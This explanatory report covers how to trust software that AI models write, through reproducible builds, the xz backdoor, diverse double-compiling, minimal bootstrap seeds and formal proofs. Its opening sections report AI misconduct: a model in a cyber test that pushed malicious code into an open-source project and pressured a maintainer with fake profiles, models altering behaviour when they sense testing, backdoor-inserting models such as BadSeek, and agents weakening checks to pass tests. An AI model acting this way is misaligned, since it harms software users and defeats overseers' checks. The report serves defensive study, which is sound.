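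This is closer to Thompson's attack, because the habit is in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. One reader of Schneier's blog compared a model's weights to machine code, since publishing them does not reveal what went into them. In a report quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

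### Would a model tamper with code on its own account?

Anthropic's August report considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including by leaving backdoors in code to help future misaligned models. The company rates the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the higher overall rating to greater uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept the rating for Claude Opus 5.5 later in September.

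The rating covers only catastrophic harm, not sloppy code or unintended errors, so a model could fail half of Veracode's tests without affecting the rating.

One of the incidents did involve tampering with code. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Anthropic that in the worst case the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person in charge. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the public version's safeguards were off.

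The model was trying to pass its test, and nobody has reported that it was trying to set things up for a future model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two underlying problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These are a more immediate concern than a long-term plot for someone who lets an agent maintain an executor. An agent under pressure to make a failing test pass might weaken the check that the test exercises. The stubs that Claude wrote to get Bun to compile were a mild example of meeting the immediate goal but missing its purpose.

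thezvi accepts a "low" rating but doubts some of the reasoning behind it, which relies on Anthropic noticing if its models behaved badly. Anthropic had to search about 141,000 old test transcripts to find three earlier break-ins, and it began that search only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth case, from January, which came to light in August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

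Newer models make such assessments harder to interpret. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model believed it was being tested and let this influence a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

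## Reproducible builds when a model produces the source

Reviewing the payment gate's source code protects users only if the binary they run comes from that source. Most people download binaries that somebody else built, and a reproducible build lets outsiders check that a binary came from the reviewed source.

### How two builders check each other

Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, describe the method, which has four steps:

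1. The developers fix the exact version of the source and of every tool and library that the build uses. Debian, a Linux-based operating system, records these in a small file for each package (a piece of software ready to install).
2. They remove anything else that could affect the result.
3. Independent parties recreate the same set-up and build the program themselves.
4. Each party calculates a hash of the result, a short code derived from every byte of the file, and they compare hashes. Two files that differ in a single bit will practically always have different hashes.

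Most of the work in making a build reproducible is removing variation. Timestamps are the biggest cause, because many tools write the current date into their output. Developers usually leave the date out or use the date of the last change to the source. Some compilers also record the build folder, so developers tell them to store a relative path. Operating systems can list the same files in a different order on different machines, so the build has to sort them. The build also has to give the same result whatever the computer's language and time zone.

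Debian looks for leftover variation by building each package twice under conditions that differ in more than 30 ways. In the second build, for example, the clock is 18 months ahead and the system lists files in reverse order.

Suppose two builders, A and B, compile the payment gate and publish their hashes, shortened here to four characters.

| What has happened | A's hash | B's hash | Comparison |
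|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 4c1f | 4c1f | Match |
| An intruder on A's machine adds the exempt account | 9e02 | 4c1f | Mismatch |
| The exempt account is in the source | 71ba | 71ba | Match |
| A and B use the same backdoored compiler | d350 | d350 | Match |

If builders report different hashes, something is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which builder to trust. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest having many builders and trusting the hash that more than half of them report, so an attacker would have to take over at least half. This only works if the builders are independent, because one intruder could compromise all the builders that rent machines from the same company.

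A rebuild with an independent compiler can expose a backdoored compiler, but not a backdoor in the source.

### Debian, Arch Linux and NixOS

In May 2026 Debian began blocking new packages from its next release, Debian 14, if its rebuilding service cannot reproduce them. It also blocks existing packages that stop being reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers added in a follow-up message that maintainers can ask for exceptions.

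The rebuilding service recreates the recorded set-up, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the one Debian ships. This test is easier to pass than the one with the reversed file order and the wrong clock, but Gevers argues that it is the one that matters to users. If an intruder tampered with Debian's official build machine, two test builds on other machines would still match each other. In its May report, Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, says the technique can reveal a compromised build system only when someone rebuilds the shipped packages.

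| Collection | Date | Reproducible | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13, for ordinary PCs | April 2026 | 96.9% | Two builds under different conditions |
| Debian 14 (in development), for ordinary PCs | June 2026 | 95.4% | Two builds under different conditions |
| Debian 14, packages that suit any processor | May 2026 | 98.3% | Rebuild of the shipped package |
| Arch Linux | March 2025 | 86.3% | Rebuild of the shipped package |
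| NixOS | 2017–2023 | 69% to 91% | Rebuild of past versions |

The Debian figures come from Reproducible Builds' *Overview of released suites*, the project's Reproducible Builds page for Debian 14, and It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. Arch Linux's *Reproducible status* lists results from Arch's own verifier. The NixOS range comes from *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), which attributes about 15% of the failures to embedded dates.

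*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that lets NixOS users help check whether builds are reproducible. After each build, a user's computer signs a statement of what it built and the resulting hash, and sends it to a shared database. The database had collected more than 150,000 reports by the time of the paper. It still runs on one central server, though the builds run on many users' machines.

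Independent checks on Arch have found mistakes. Researchers who set up their own verifier discovered a packaging fault that affected 16 packages related to Certbot, a tool that obtains certificates for websites. The official verifier listed the text-search tool grep as reproducible, but a user who rebuilt it got a different file. The build downloads translations from a remote site, so its result depends on when it runs.

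Such accidents make tampering harder to notice. Arch's page listed 2,026 packages that did not match, so one more mismatch caused by an attacker would not have stood out. This is a good reason for Debian to block mismatched packages instead of just listing them.

A match can also become harder to repeat over time. In its July report, Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. The researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could rebuild 83%, and 94% of those rebuilds still matched, so outsiders could still verify about 78% of the app versions. The main obstacle was that software needed for the builds was no longer available.

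Rates are much lower in some other software repositories. The same report covers a study of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. A program that ignores differences its rules classify as harmless matched 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source. Anyone who accepts those matches also has to trust those rules.

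Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, did even worse. In its February report, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a test of 2,000 public projects that include instructions for building a Docker image. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible without changes to the set-up. Changing the set-up raised the share to about 21%.

### The xz backdoor of 2024

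XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems rely on. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about three years gaining the maintainer's trust, then inserted a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On some systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through ssh, the program people use to log in to remote computers. Freund (2024) reported it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* after investigating why logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

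The attacker had split the backdoor between two places. Most of it was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The instructions that activated it during a build were only in the release archive, a bundle of source files that the maintainer publishes with each version. Many Linux systems built xz from that archive, but anyone reading the repository would have found no instructions that used the hidden code.

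Release archives often differ from the repository for good reasons. For example, maintainers add ready-made manuals and configuration scripts so that others need fewer tools to build the program. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, Josefsson (2025) says poor auditing of these differences was one factor that enabled the attack, and calls the auditing hard and boring work.

A reproducible build from the release archive would not have exposed the backdoor, because everyone who built it on a targeted system would have got the same malicious library. Diverse double-compiling would have missed it too, since the compiler was clean.

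Debian has since gained a service that compares the source archives its developers upload with the original projects' versions (Reproducible Builds, 2025). It would catch a Debian developer who altered an archive, but it would not have caught the xz attack, because the original project's own archive was malicious.

Freund pointed out on the day of the disclosure that building from the repository would have left the backdoor inactive. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) recommends doing so wherever possible, using archives that a site such as GitHub generates automatically. Jia Tan could still have added the missing instructions to the repository, but other developers could then have seen them there.

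NixOS could not easily follow this advice for xz. Building xz from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, and building autoconf requires xz. NixOS avoids the circle by starting from the release archive, which already contains the files that autoconf would generate.

Malka therefore proposes building xz a second time, from the repository, once the other tools exist. If nobody has tampered with the release archive, the two results should be identical. They were identical for a clean version. At first they also matched for the malicious version, because the backdoor activated only during builds of packages for systems such as Debian and Fedora. When Malka imitated that condition, the library from the release archive was 258 KB instead of 210 KB, so the two results no longer matched. The method detects the backdoor only if it is active in the build being checked.

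Maintainers could instead make the release archive reproducible, as the database project PostgreSQL does. Anyone can then regenerate the archive from the repository and compare hashes. That comparison would have exposed the altered xz archive on any system, but maintainers have to adopt the practice, and Jia Tan had no reason to do so.

For projects that have not done so, an auditor first has to find the point in the repository's history that a release came from. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool that finds this point by comparing file contents. In a test on 2,984 Python packages, relying on version labels failed for 15% of them and would have left auditors with more than 10.3 million changes to examine. VCAligner reduced that to under 65,000.

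### If the prompt is the source

Suppose the bank keeps only a prompt, "Write a payment gate that refuses every payment above $1,000", and has a model write the code again for each release. The prompt is now the source, and the model is part of the build. To make that build reproducible, the bank must run the same model weights with the same settings and software, and probably on the same type of processor.

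Agents add many more inputs, since each test result or file an agent reads can change what it writes next. Kling steered the LibJS port with hundreds of prompts, and Sumner kept correcting the process while Claude ported Bun. With 64 instances of Claude working at once, even the order in which they finished could have affected the code. Mudasiru's replay tool would not help, because it plays back recorded responses, which already contain the code.

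If an outside company hosts the model and keeps the weights private, independent builders cannot run their own copy. The company may also withdraw the model, and the bank would then be in the same position as the F-Droid apps whose build tools had disappeared.

### Why the same prompt can give different code

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. Developers can switch off this randomness by making the software always pick the token with the highest score.

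The output can still vary because the order of additions can change a rounded total, as in the earlier example of adding two 4s to 1,000. A company that hosts a model processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

A tiny change in the scores usually makes no difference, but it can reverse the order of two tokens whose scores are almost equal. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different token. In the payment gate, the two tokens might be `>` and `>=`, and the choice between them would decide whether the gate refuses a payment of exactly $1,000.

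In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab switched off random choice in an open model, gave it the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

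They then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were the same. The repeatable version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model. Builders with different processors or software could still get different results, so the independent parties in a reproducible build would need to match both closely.

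### Identical code from weights that nobody can read

Even if two builders get exactly the same code from the same prompt, the match only rules out tampering confined to one of their machines. They used the same weights, so a backdoor inserted by the model could appear in both builds, just as it could if they shared a backdoored compiler. BadSeek, a model its maker trained to insert backdoors, could give every builder the same one.

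An auditor who distrusts a compiler can read its source, but a model's weights have no readable equivalent to check line by line. Researchers can learn something about a model by studying its internal activity and testing it, but neither method can establish that the model will never exempt an account.

A prompt is also less precise than a program. The C standard defines what a valid C program means, so two correct compilers should turn it into binaries that behave the same way. The bank's prompt does not specify whether amounts are in dollars or cents, or what to do with an amount the gate cannot read. Two models that nobody has tampered with could produce gates that differ on both points. Comparing the gates would be a good way to find gaps in the prompt, but a difference would not be evidence of tampering. If the bank rewrote the prompt to settle every such case, the prompt would be close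 to a program.

Other techniques prove where a binary came from without anyone repeating the build. The February report from Reproducible Builds describes a method by Ron and Monperrus in which the build produces a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler made the binary from particular source code. Kettle, a system described in the project's May report, uses special hardware to sign a record of the source, tools and result. A similar record could state which model wrote a program and from what prompt, even if the model's output varied, but people would still have to examine the code.

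### Storing the code that the model wrote

The simpler option is to save the generated code and treat it as the source. The model then doesn't need to produce the same code again, just as a programmer doesn't need to type the same program twice. Builders start from the saved code and compare hashes as usual. The developers of LibJS, Bun and Claude's C compiler all kept the code the models wrote.

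Storing the code also preserves the value of earlier checks. Regehr's 200,000 clean tests apply to one version of a compiler. If a model wrote that compiler again from a prompt, the new version might contain different mistakes, and the testing would have to start over. With stored code, reviewers can concentrate on the lines that have changed.

A project would lose much of this benefit if a model generated some of its files only at release time. The release archive would then contain code missing from the repository, as the xz archive did. Auditors would expect the two to differ, and if the model's output varied, they could not regenerate the files to check them. Developers should therefore commit generated code to the repository before building a release from it.

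The prompt is still worth keeping as a record of what somebody asked for. A reviewer who finds a limit of 100,000 in the gate could look up the prompt and see that the bank wanted $1,000.

People may not read code even when it is stored, and they probably haven't read most of Bun's million lines of Rust. But if someone later found a backdoor in those lines, reproducible builds would let them identify which published binaries contained it.

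## Checking a compiler with a second, independent compiler

Comparing hashes can't reveal a backdoor if both builders use the same backdoored compiler, so one of them has to start from a different compiler. But two compilers normally produce different binaries from the same source even when neither has a backdoor, so comparing their output directly would raise false alarms. Diverse double-compiling avoids this by compiling twice.

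The programmer Henry Spencer outlined the idea in a few sentences in 1998. David A. Wheeler named it and published a paper on it in 2005. His 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proves that the method works under stated assumptions and reports trials on real compilers.

### Two compilations and one comparison

Suppose a bank has a compiler's binary, cA, and the source code it supposedly came from, sA. The bank obtains a second compiler, cT, from somewhere else. Wheeler writes c(s, x) for the binary that results from compiling source s with compiler x. In the simplest case, the check has three steps:

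1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler: stage1 = c(sA, cT).
2. Compile the same source again with the result: stage2 = c(sA, stage1).
3. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

The binaries stage1 and cA will almost certainly differ, because different compilers produced them. But both come from the same source, so they should behave the same way. Wheeler compares this to a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will produce different binaries of it, but both binaries must print 4. A compiler's output is another binary, so stage1 and an untampered copy of the suspect compiler should produce identical files when they compile sA.

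If cA contains Thompson's backdoor, its source is still clean. Unless the second compiler inserts the same backdoor, neither stage1 nor stage2 will contain it, so stage2 will not match cA.

| Source sA | Suspect binary cA | Second compiler cT | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Match |
| Clean | Backdoored | Clean | Mismatch |
| Clean | Backdoored | Inserts the same backdoor | Match |
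| Contains the backdoor | Backdoored | Clean | Match |

These steps assume that the suspect compiler was compiled by a copy of itself, which was the only case in the 2005 paper. Often an older version, called the parent, compiled it instead. The dissertation covers this case by compiling the parent's source, sP, in the first step, so that stage2 = c(sA, c(sP, cT)).

Wheeler recommends that testers first check their setup by repeating the suspect compiler's original build and confirming that it produces cA again. If it produces a different file, the tester has the wrong settings or the wrong version of a library. A match doesn't show that the compiler is safe, because a backdoored compiler would also pass.

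### What the proof concludes

Wheeler wrote the argument in formal logic and had an automatic theorem prover find the proofs. The main result is that if stage2 and cA are identical, then cA does what sA says and nothing more, less or different. The proof is short:

1. Assume that cT translates sP correctly. Then stage1 behaves as sP says.
2. Assume that sP describes a compiler that can translate sA correctly. Then stage1 translates sA correctly, so stage2 behaves as sA says.
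3. If cA has the same bits as stage2, it also behaves as sA says.

The first assumption is the hardest to be sure of. The tester must also trust the computer that runs the check, the program that compares the files, and the way the files were transferred to that computer. An infected operating system could supply a clean copy of the compiler for comparison but run a different one. To guard against this, Wheeler suggests shutting that system down and reading the file directly from its disk.

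A second proof shows that stage2 and cA must match if nobody has tampered with anything, the parent compiler is deterministic when it compiles sA, and the parent compiler's source avoids features that compilers treat differently. A mismatch therefore means that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which one. The cause could be a backdoor, a bug or a wrong setting.

A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless. If the compiler's source openly included code to add an exempt account to every payment gate, the compiler would still pass the check. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives a real example that the method would not normally catch. In 2016, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio quietly added usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled.

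Somebody still has to read the source, which is a serious limitation for compilers written by models. At 300 lines an hour, the rate used earlier, one reviewer would need about 42 working days to read the 100,000 lines of Claude's C compiler.

A match also covers only the version checked. In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a post to a security mailing list, Wheeler describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker puts a self-reproducing backdoor in the source of one version, waits for the victim to compile it, and removes it from the source of the next version. The victim compiles the clean source with the infected binary and gets another infected binary. Checking only the version before the attack would miss this, so every version needs its own check.

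### Wheeler's trials

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers.

| Compiler under test | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc 0.9.22, a small C compiler | GCC 3.4.3 | Match, after two small changes to tcc |
| A small compiler for the language Lisp | GNU Clisp | Match |
| A backdoored version of that Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Mismatch |
| The C compiler in GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's icc 11.0 | Match, after a correction to GCC's build process |

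Only the Lisp trial involved a backdoor. Another researcher had written both Lisp compilers, and the bad one could compile the clean source and reproduce itself, as Thompson's did. The comparison failed, and a list of the differences quickly showed that the suspect binary checked for a login program and inserted extra code into it.

The trial with tcc failed at first, although nobody had tampered with anything. One cause was an error with signed numbers, much like those in Claude's C compiler. Ordinary PC processors can store a constant between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four. tcc checks whether a constant fits by shrinking it to eight bits, expanding it again and comparing the result with the original. When tcc compiled its own source, it got the expansion wrong for negative numbers. The resulting compiler treated −36 as not fitting in one byte and wrote a six-byte instruction instead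 of a three-byte one. When GCC compiled the same source, the check worked and the resulting compiler wrote the shorter instruction, which did the same thing but made the files differ.

The other cause was two bytes of leftover memory. A certain kind of number takes up 10 bytes, but tcc stored it in 12 and never set the last two. Their contents had no effect on the program but depended on the environment in which tcc ran.

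Most of the trouble with GCC came from reproducing its build. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to recreate the GCC binary shipped with Fedora, a Linux-based system, but failed because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built the binary. Wheeler therefore built a new GCC binary to test. The build folder's name ended up in the binary, so it had to be the same both times. The files still differed after he fixed this. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process reused a library from the first stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished compiler contained code compiled by two different compilers. The files matched once he forced the build to recompile the library.

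The trials with tcc and GCC show that the method is practical, but they are weak evidence that the compilers people were using at the time were safe. In the tcc trial, GCC had also compiled the first tcc in the chain that led to the suspect binary, so a backdoor in GCC aimed at tcc could have affected both binaries being compared. In the GCC trial, Wheeler did not test the assembler or linker.

Those exclusions matter because, as Malka and colleagues argue, a tampered strip like the one in their NixOS attack would affect both sides of the comparison. Their argument holds for the narrow version of the check, which Wheeler used on GCC. His dissertation also describes a broader version, in which "the compiler" means every program the tester wants to check, up to the whole operating system, and the tester rebuilds all of it in a separate environment. A different, clean strip would then process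 stage2, and the comparison would expose the infection. The broader version takes much more work, and Wheeler listed recompiling an operating system this way as a future project.

### Why a poor compiler is good enough

The second compiler has to compile only the suspect compiler's source correctly. It can be slow, produce slow code, and lack any feature that this source does not use. It can even produce code for a different type of processor, as long as the tester has a machine that can run stage1. Wheeler points out that it could also contain backdoors, provided that none of them affects how it compiles this source.

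Ordinary bugs in the second compiler usually cause false alarms. Suppose cT mistranslates one line of sA. If stage1 doesn't need that line to compile sA, the result is still right. If it does, stage1 will probably crash or produce a file that differs from cA. To hide a backdoor, the bug would have to make stage2 identical to the backdoored binary, including the code that recognises the login program, which is too unlikely to worry about.

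A false alarm can still take a long time to explain, as Wheeler found with GCC. Sometimes another round of compiling helps. In *Bootstrappable builds*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a reader replying to josh (2021) recalled cases in which the starting compiler had slightly miscompiled GCC. The second and third stages differed, but the fourth matched the third because GCC had by then compiled itself enough times to remove the effect.

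A backdoor that both compilers share is much more dangerous, because it causes a false pass. For this to happen, the second compiler would have to recognise the suspect compiler's source and insert the backdoor into stage1, which would then insert it into stage2. Stage2 would have to match cA exactly, so two different backdoors would not be enough.

To defeat this check, an attacker must tamper with the second compiler in advance, without knowing which one the tester will choose. The tester can choose after the attack has taken place, use several compilers in turn, or write one and keep it secret. A single clean compiler is enough to expose the backdoor, so the attacker must have infected every compiler the tester uses. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to protect everything.

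Wheeler also gives two reasons for the bank not to use cT for everything, even if it trusts cT. A compiler good enough for the check may be too slow or limited for daily work. Using cT for everything would also make the bank depend entirely on it, so anyone who tampered with cT could infect everything. As long as the bank uses cT only as a check, an attacker has to tamper with both compilers.

### Building everything from a few hundred bytes

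The second compiler is itself a binary that came from some earlier compiler. One way to avoid trusting that earlier compiler is to start with a program so small that people can check every byte. In the LWN discussion *Compiling Rust with GCC*, mjg59 (2022) describes writing a trivial assembler directly in machine code, using it to build a better one, and then building a simple C compiler, a very old GCC and finally a modern GCC. That modern GCC can serve as the second compiler.

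The Guix and Nix projects now build their systems in roughly this way, using a chain of small programs called stage0. The chain begins with hex0, which reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips the comments, and writes one byte for each pair of digits. A programmer can therefore write a machine-code program as text, with a comment explaining each instruction.

The seed is a ready-made copy of hex0, whose source is such a text file. The Guix manual shows that common text tools can turn that file into the same binary, so Guix counts the binary as source. The binary is 357 bytes, or 714 hexadecimal digits, which would fit on one printed page. Someone who knows the processor's instructions can check all of it by hand.

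Each program in the chain builds a slightly more capable one. In Guix, hex0 builds hex1, followed by a few simple assemblers and linkers. These build M2-Planet, a compiler for a small part of C. M2-Planet builds Mes, which contains a fuller C compiler, and Guix can then build older and then newer versions of the usual tools. When Janneke announced this "full-source bootstrap" in 2023, more than 22,000 packages and build steps in Guix traced back to the 357-byte hex0.

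NixOS made the same change for ordinary PCs in January 2026. Its previous seed, a bundle of ready-made programs, took up about 130 MB in 2021, and the new one is 181 bytes. When someone asked in NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a developers' chat, whether those platforms still needed the old bundles, the reply was "they're gone". The seed's size depends on its version, and the company Helsing describes starting from a 256-byte one in another article called *Trusting Trust*.

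A tiny seed does not remove the need for trust in everything else. The NixOS developers list four things that do not come from source:

- PC hardware and its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine
- a running Linux kernel
- a program that can carry out Nix's build instructions
- the seed

A backdoor in the kernel could alter any file during the build, no matter how small the seed is. The developers say the live-bootstrap project can address the kernel and the build program by starting from an even barer machine. Wheeler also mentions builder-hex0, a small kernel designed for building compilers without a ready-made binary.

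Wheeler thinks diverse double-compiling could in principle apply to chips too, but comparing two chips is far harder than comparing two files because real chips have small defects and manufacturers often keep the exact layout secret, even from the chip's designers. Gabriel Somlo has built a computer that can rebuild its own software and hardware design, using a chip that its owner configures after buying it. In 2020 it ran at about 65 MHz, which is very slow by modern standards. Someone could also tamper with this kind of chip, but the manufacturer would know much less about how the buyer planned to use it.

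A bootstrap reduces the number of binaries that people must trust, and diverse double-compiling can check the ones that remain. Developers checked the C compiler in Mes this way, building it on Guix, Nix and Debian with three major versions of GCC, and got the same file each time. Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of his method on a binary apart from his own trials. He adds that it increased confidence only to a limited extent, because all three builds used GCC and shared other components. The developers later repeated the result with tcc.

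The Camlboot project combined the two methods for the programming language OCaml. According to Malka and colleagues, it uses a series of simple implementations to build the real one, then checks the result with diverse compilation.

### Second compilers written by models

For some languages, only one compiler can handle the suspect compiler's source. In such cases, Wheeler advised adapting an existing compiler or writing a new one. This used to be a large job even for a limited compiler, but AI models have made it much cheaper. Claude's C compiler cost just under $20,000 to build in February 2026, and Huang and colleagues had agents write one for $44.38. The bank could order several compilers, each from a different company's model, and keep them private. If it ordered them after obtaining the suspect binary, nobody could have designed that binary's backdoor to match them.

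A model-written compiler also has an advantage against Thompson's attack, because the backdoor is in the compiler's binary and not in its source. A model that learned from GCC's published source code would not copy any backdoor in a GCC binary. If Claude largely translated GCC's code, as Lattner believes, the new compiler could still contain mistakes from GCC's source, which would be a problem for a test of GCC's correctness.

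However, Wheeler prefers a second compiler much older than the suspect, because nobody could have given it a backdoor aimed at a program that did not yet exist. A new compiler written by a model lacks this protection, since an attacker who controls the model could have it insert a backdoor aimed at any compiler already in use.

The new compiler also depends on other tools. A tester who suspected the Rust compiler, assembler or linker behind Claude's C compiler would have to replace them. Claude's compiler also could not compile a current GCC, because it handles only C and GCC's developers switched to C++ more than ten years ago. An older GCC or tcc would be a more realistic target. A model could instead write the second compiler in the small part of C that M2-Planet accepts, and the tester could then build it from the seed without relying on a Rust binary.

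As of December 2026, no published diverse double-compile appears to use a model-written compiler, either as the suspect or as the second compiler. The many miscompilations that Regehr found in Claude's compiler would not rule out using it, because one that affected the source under test would probably cause a false alarm. A first trial on tcc would take little effort and would show how much work such alarms cause.

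### Models that make the same mistakes

The method depends on the two compilers not failing in the same way, but evidence suggests that separately written programs often do. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions failed rarely or never, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 130 inputs.

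Wheeler explains that this can happen when two programmers both get an unusually complex part of a specification wrong. But he argues that the experiment does not undermine diverse double-compiling. Knight and Leveson looked for shared mistakes over a million inputs, whereas his method has only one relevant input, the compiler's source. The method is also meant to detect a deliberate backdoor, which two teams would not write by accident.

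The one exception he allows is that the files could match even though both are wrong, if both compilers mistranslate the source in the same way. He considers this rare for mature compilers, which have passed large test suites and usually compile themselves as part of their tests. A compiler that a model has just written has much less of a track record.

Suppose a model writes a C compiler in C, and the compiler's source divides `-8u` by 2. If the compiler treats `-8u` as a signed −8, as Claude's did, it will put the wrong constant into its own binary when it compiles itself. A second compiler from the same model with the same bug will put the same wrong constant into stage1, and the files may then match even though the binary does not implement its source correctly. GCC would put the right constant into stage1, so the comparison would fail and reveal the bug if the constant affected how the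 compiler translated its own source.

Several measurements suggest that models share mistakes like this, even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, wrong answers picked at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even across companies and designs.

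Veracode's security tests from 2026 show the same kind of clustering in code, with failures concentrated where the task is hard, as they were for the students. Models failed 44% of the tests overall. If those failures were spread evenly and independently, two models would both fail a given test 19% of the time (0.44 × 0.44). But models failed about 88% of the log injection tests, so two models picked at random would both fail one of those at least 77% of the time (0.88 × 0.88).

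Two models that write compilers from the same flawed example could also produce compilers with the same flaw. All five coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested tended to copy flaws from the code around them.

None of these studies tested compilers, and two models are much more likely to give the same wrong answer on a quiz than to write compilers that produce the same wrong binary. A check wrongly passes only if both compilers' mistakes have exactly the same effect on the particular source being compiled. The figures are a good reason to doubt that two model-written compilers are independent, but they don't show how often a check would wrongly pass.

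They also concern accidental errors. To get the same backdoor into both compilers, someone would have to tamper with a model so that the second compiler it wrote recognised the suspect compiler's source and inserted a matching backdoor. Roesner and Kohno's results suggest that this would be hard to do by influencing an agent indirectly, since their trigger-word backdoor rarely spread to ordinary tasks. An attacker who controls a model's training might do better. The malicious code would then be in the second compiler's source, and because that compiler can be small, people have a realistic chance of reading all of it.

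To keep the compilers independent, at least one check should use a compiler that people wrote before models could write code, preferably from a copy kept in safe storage since then. If AI agents write the others, the agents should run on models from different companies and should not use the suspect compiler as their test oracle. Carlini's agents used GCC as their reference, and an agent that keeps changing its compiler until it agrees with GCC may copy GCC's mistakes. Every check must reproduce the same suspect binary, so a single second compiler that does not share a mistake can be enough to expose it.

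## Proving that an executor meets its specification

Diverse double-compiling can show that a binary matches its source code, but someone still has to check that the source is correct. Reading and testing can both miss code that treats a single account number differently, whereas a formal proof that the source meets its specification covers every input.

### How a proof exposes the exempt account

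In its simplest form, the payment gate is a function of an account a and an amount x:

gate(a, x) = "refuse" if x > 1,000, and "allow" otherwise

The specification is that for every a and x, if x > 1,000, then gate(a, x) = "refuse".

The proof starts with an arbitrary account and an arbitrary amount above 1,000. The condition in the code is then true, so the gate returns "refuse". No step depends on which account it is, so the result holds for all 10^16 possible account numbers without anyone having to test them.

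Now suppose the code exempts one account. The old argument still works for ordinary accounts, but for the exempt one the code returns "allow" where the specification requires "refuse". Nobody can complete the proof, because the statement is false. The proof fails in the same way for the units mistake, because a gate with a limit of 100,000 allows a payment of 40,000.

Real proofs are far too long for people to check by hand, so a proof checker does it. Two widely used proof checkers, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), are also programming languages. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's chief architect argues that the part that checks proofs should be only a few thousand lines long, so people can audit all of it.

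If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, it doesn't matter whether an expert, a model or an attacker wrote the code or the proof. This is a big advantage over having one copy of Claude review another's code, where both may misread the same line. Once the statement is right, nobody needs to read the proof, because "only its existence matters" (ImperialViolet, *We have proof automation now*, 2026).

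Until recently, proving that a program meets its specification took too much work for most software. ImperialViolet cites seL4, an operating-system kernel whose engineers spent about 10 times as long on the proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C.

### CompCert and what Csmith found in it

People wrote the C compiler CompCert mostly in Rocq, along with a proof that it translates programs correctly. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives the theorem, roughly, as saying that if CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source.

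Both conditions limit what the theorem guarantees. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, because the theorem covers only successful compilations. And if a program reads memory it has already freed, the theorem guarantees nothing about how the compiled version behaves.

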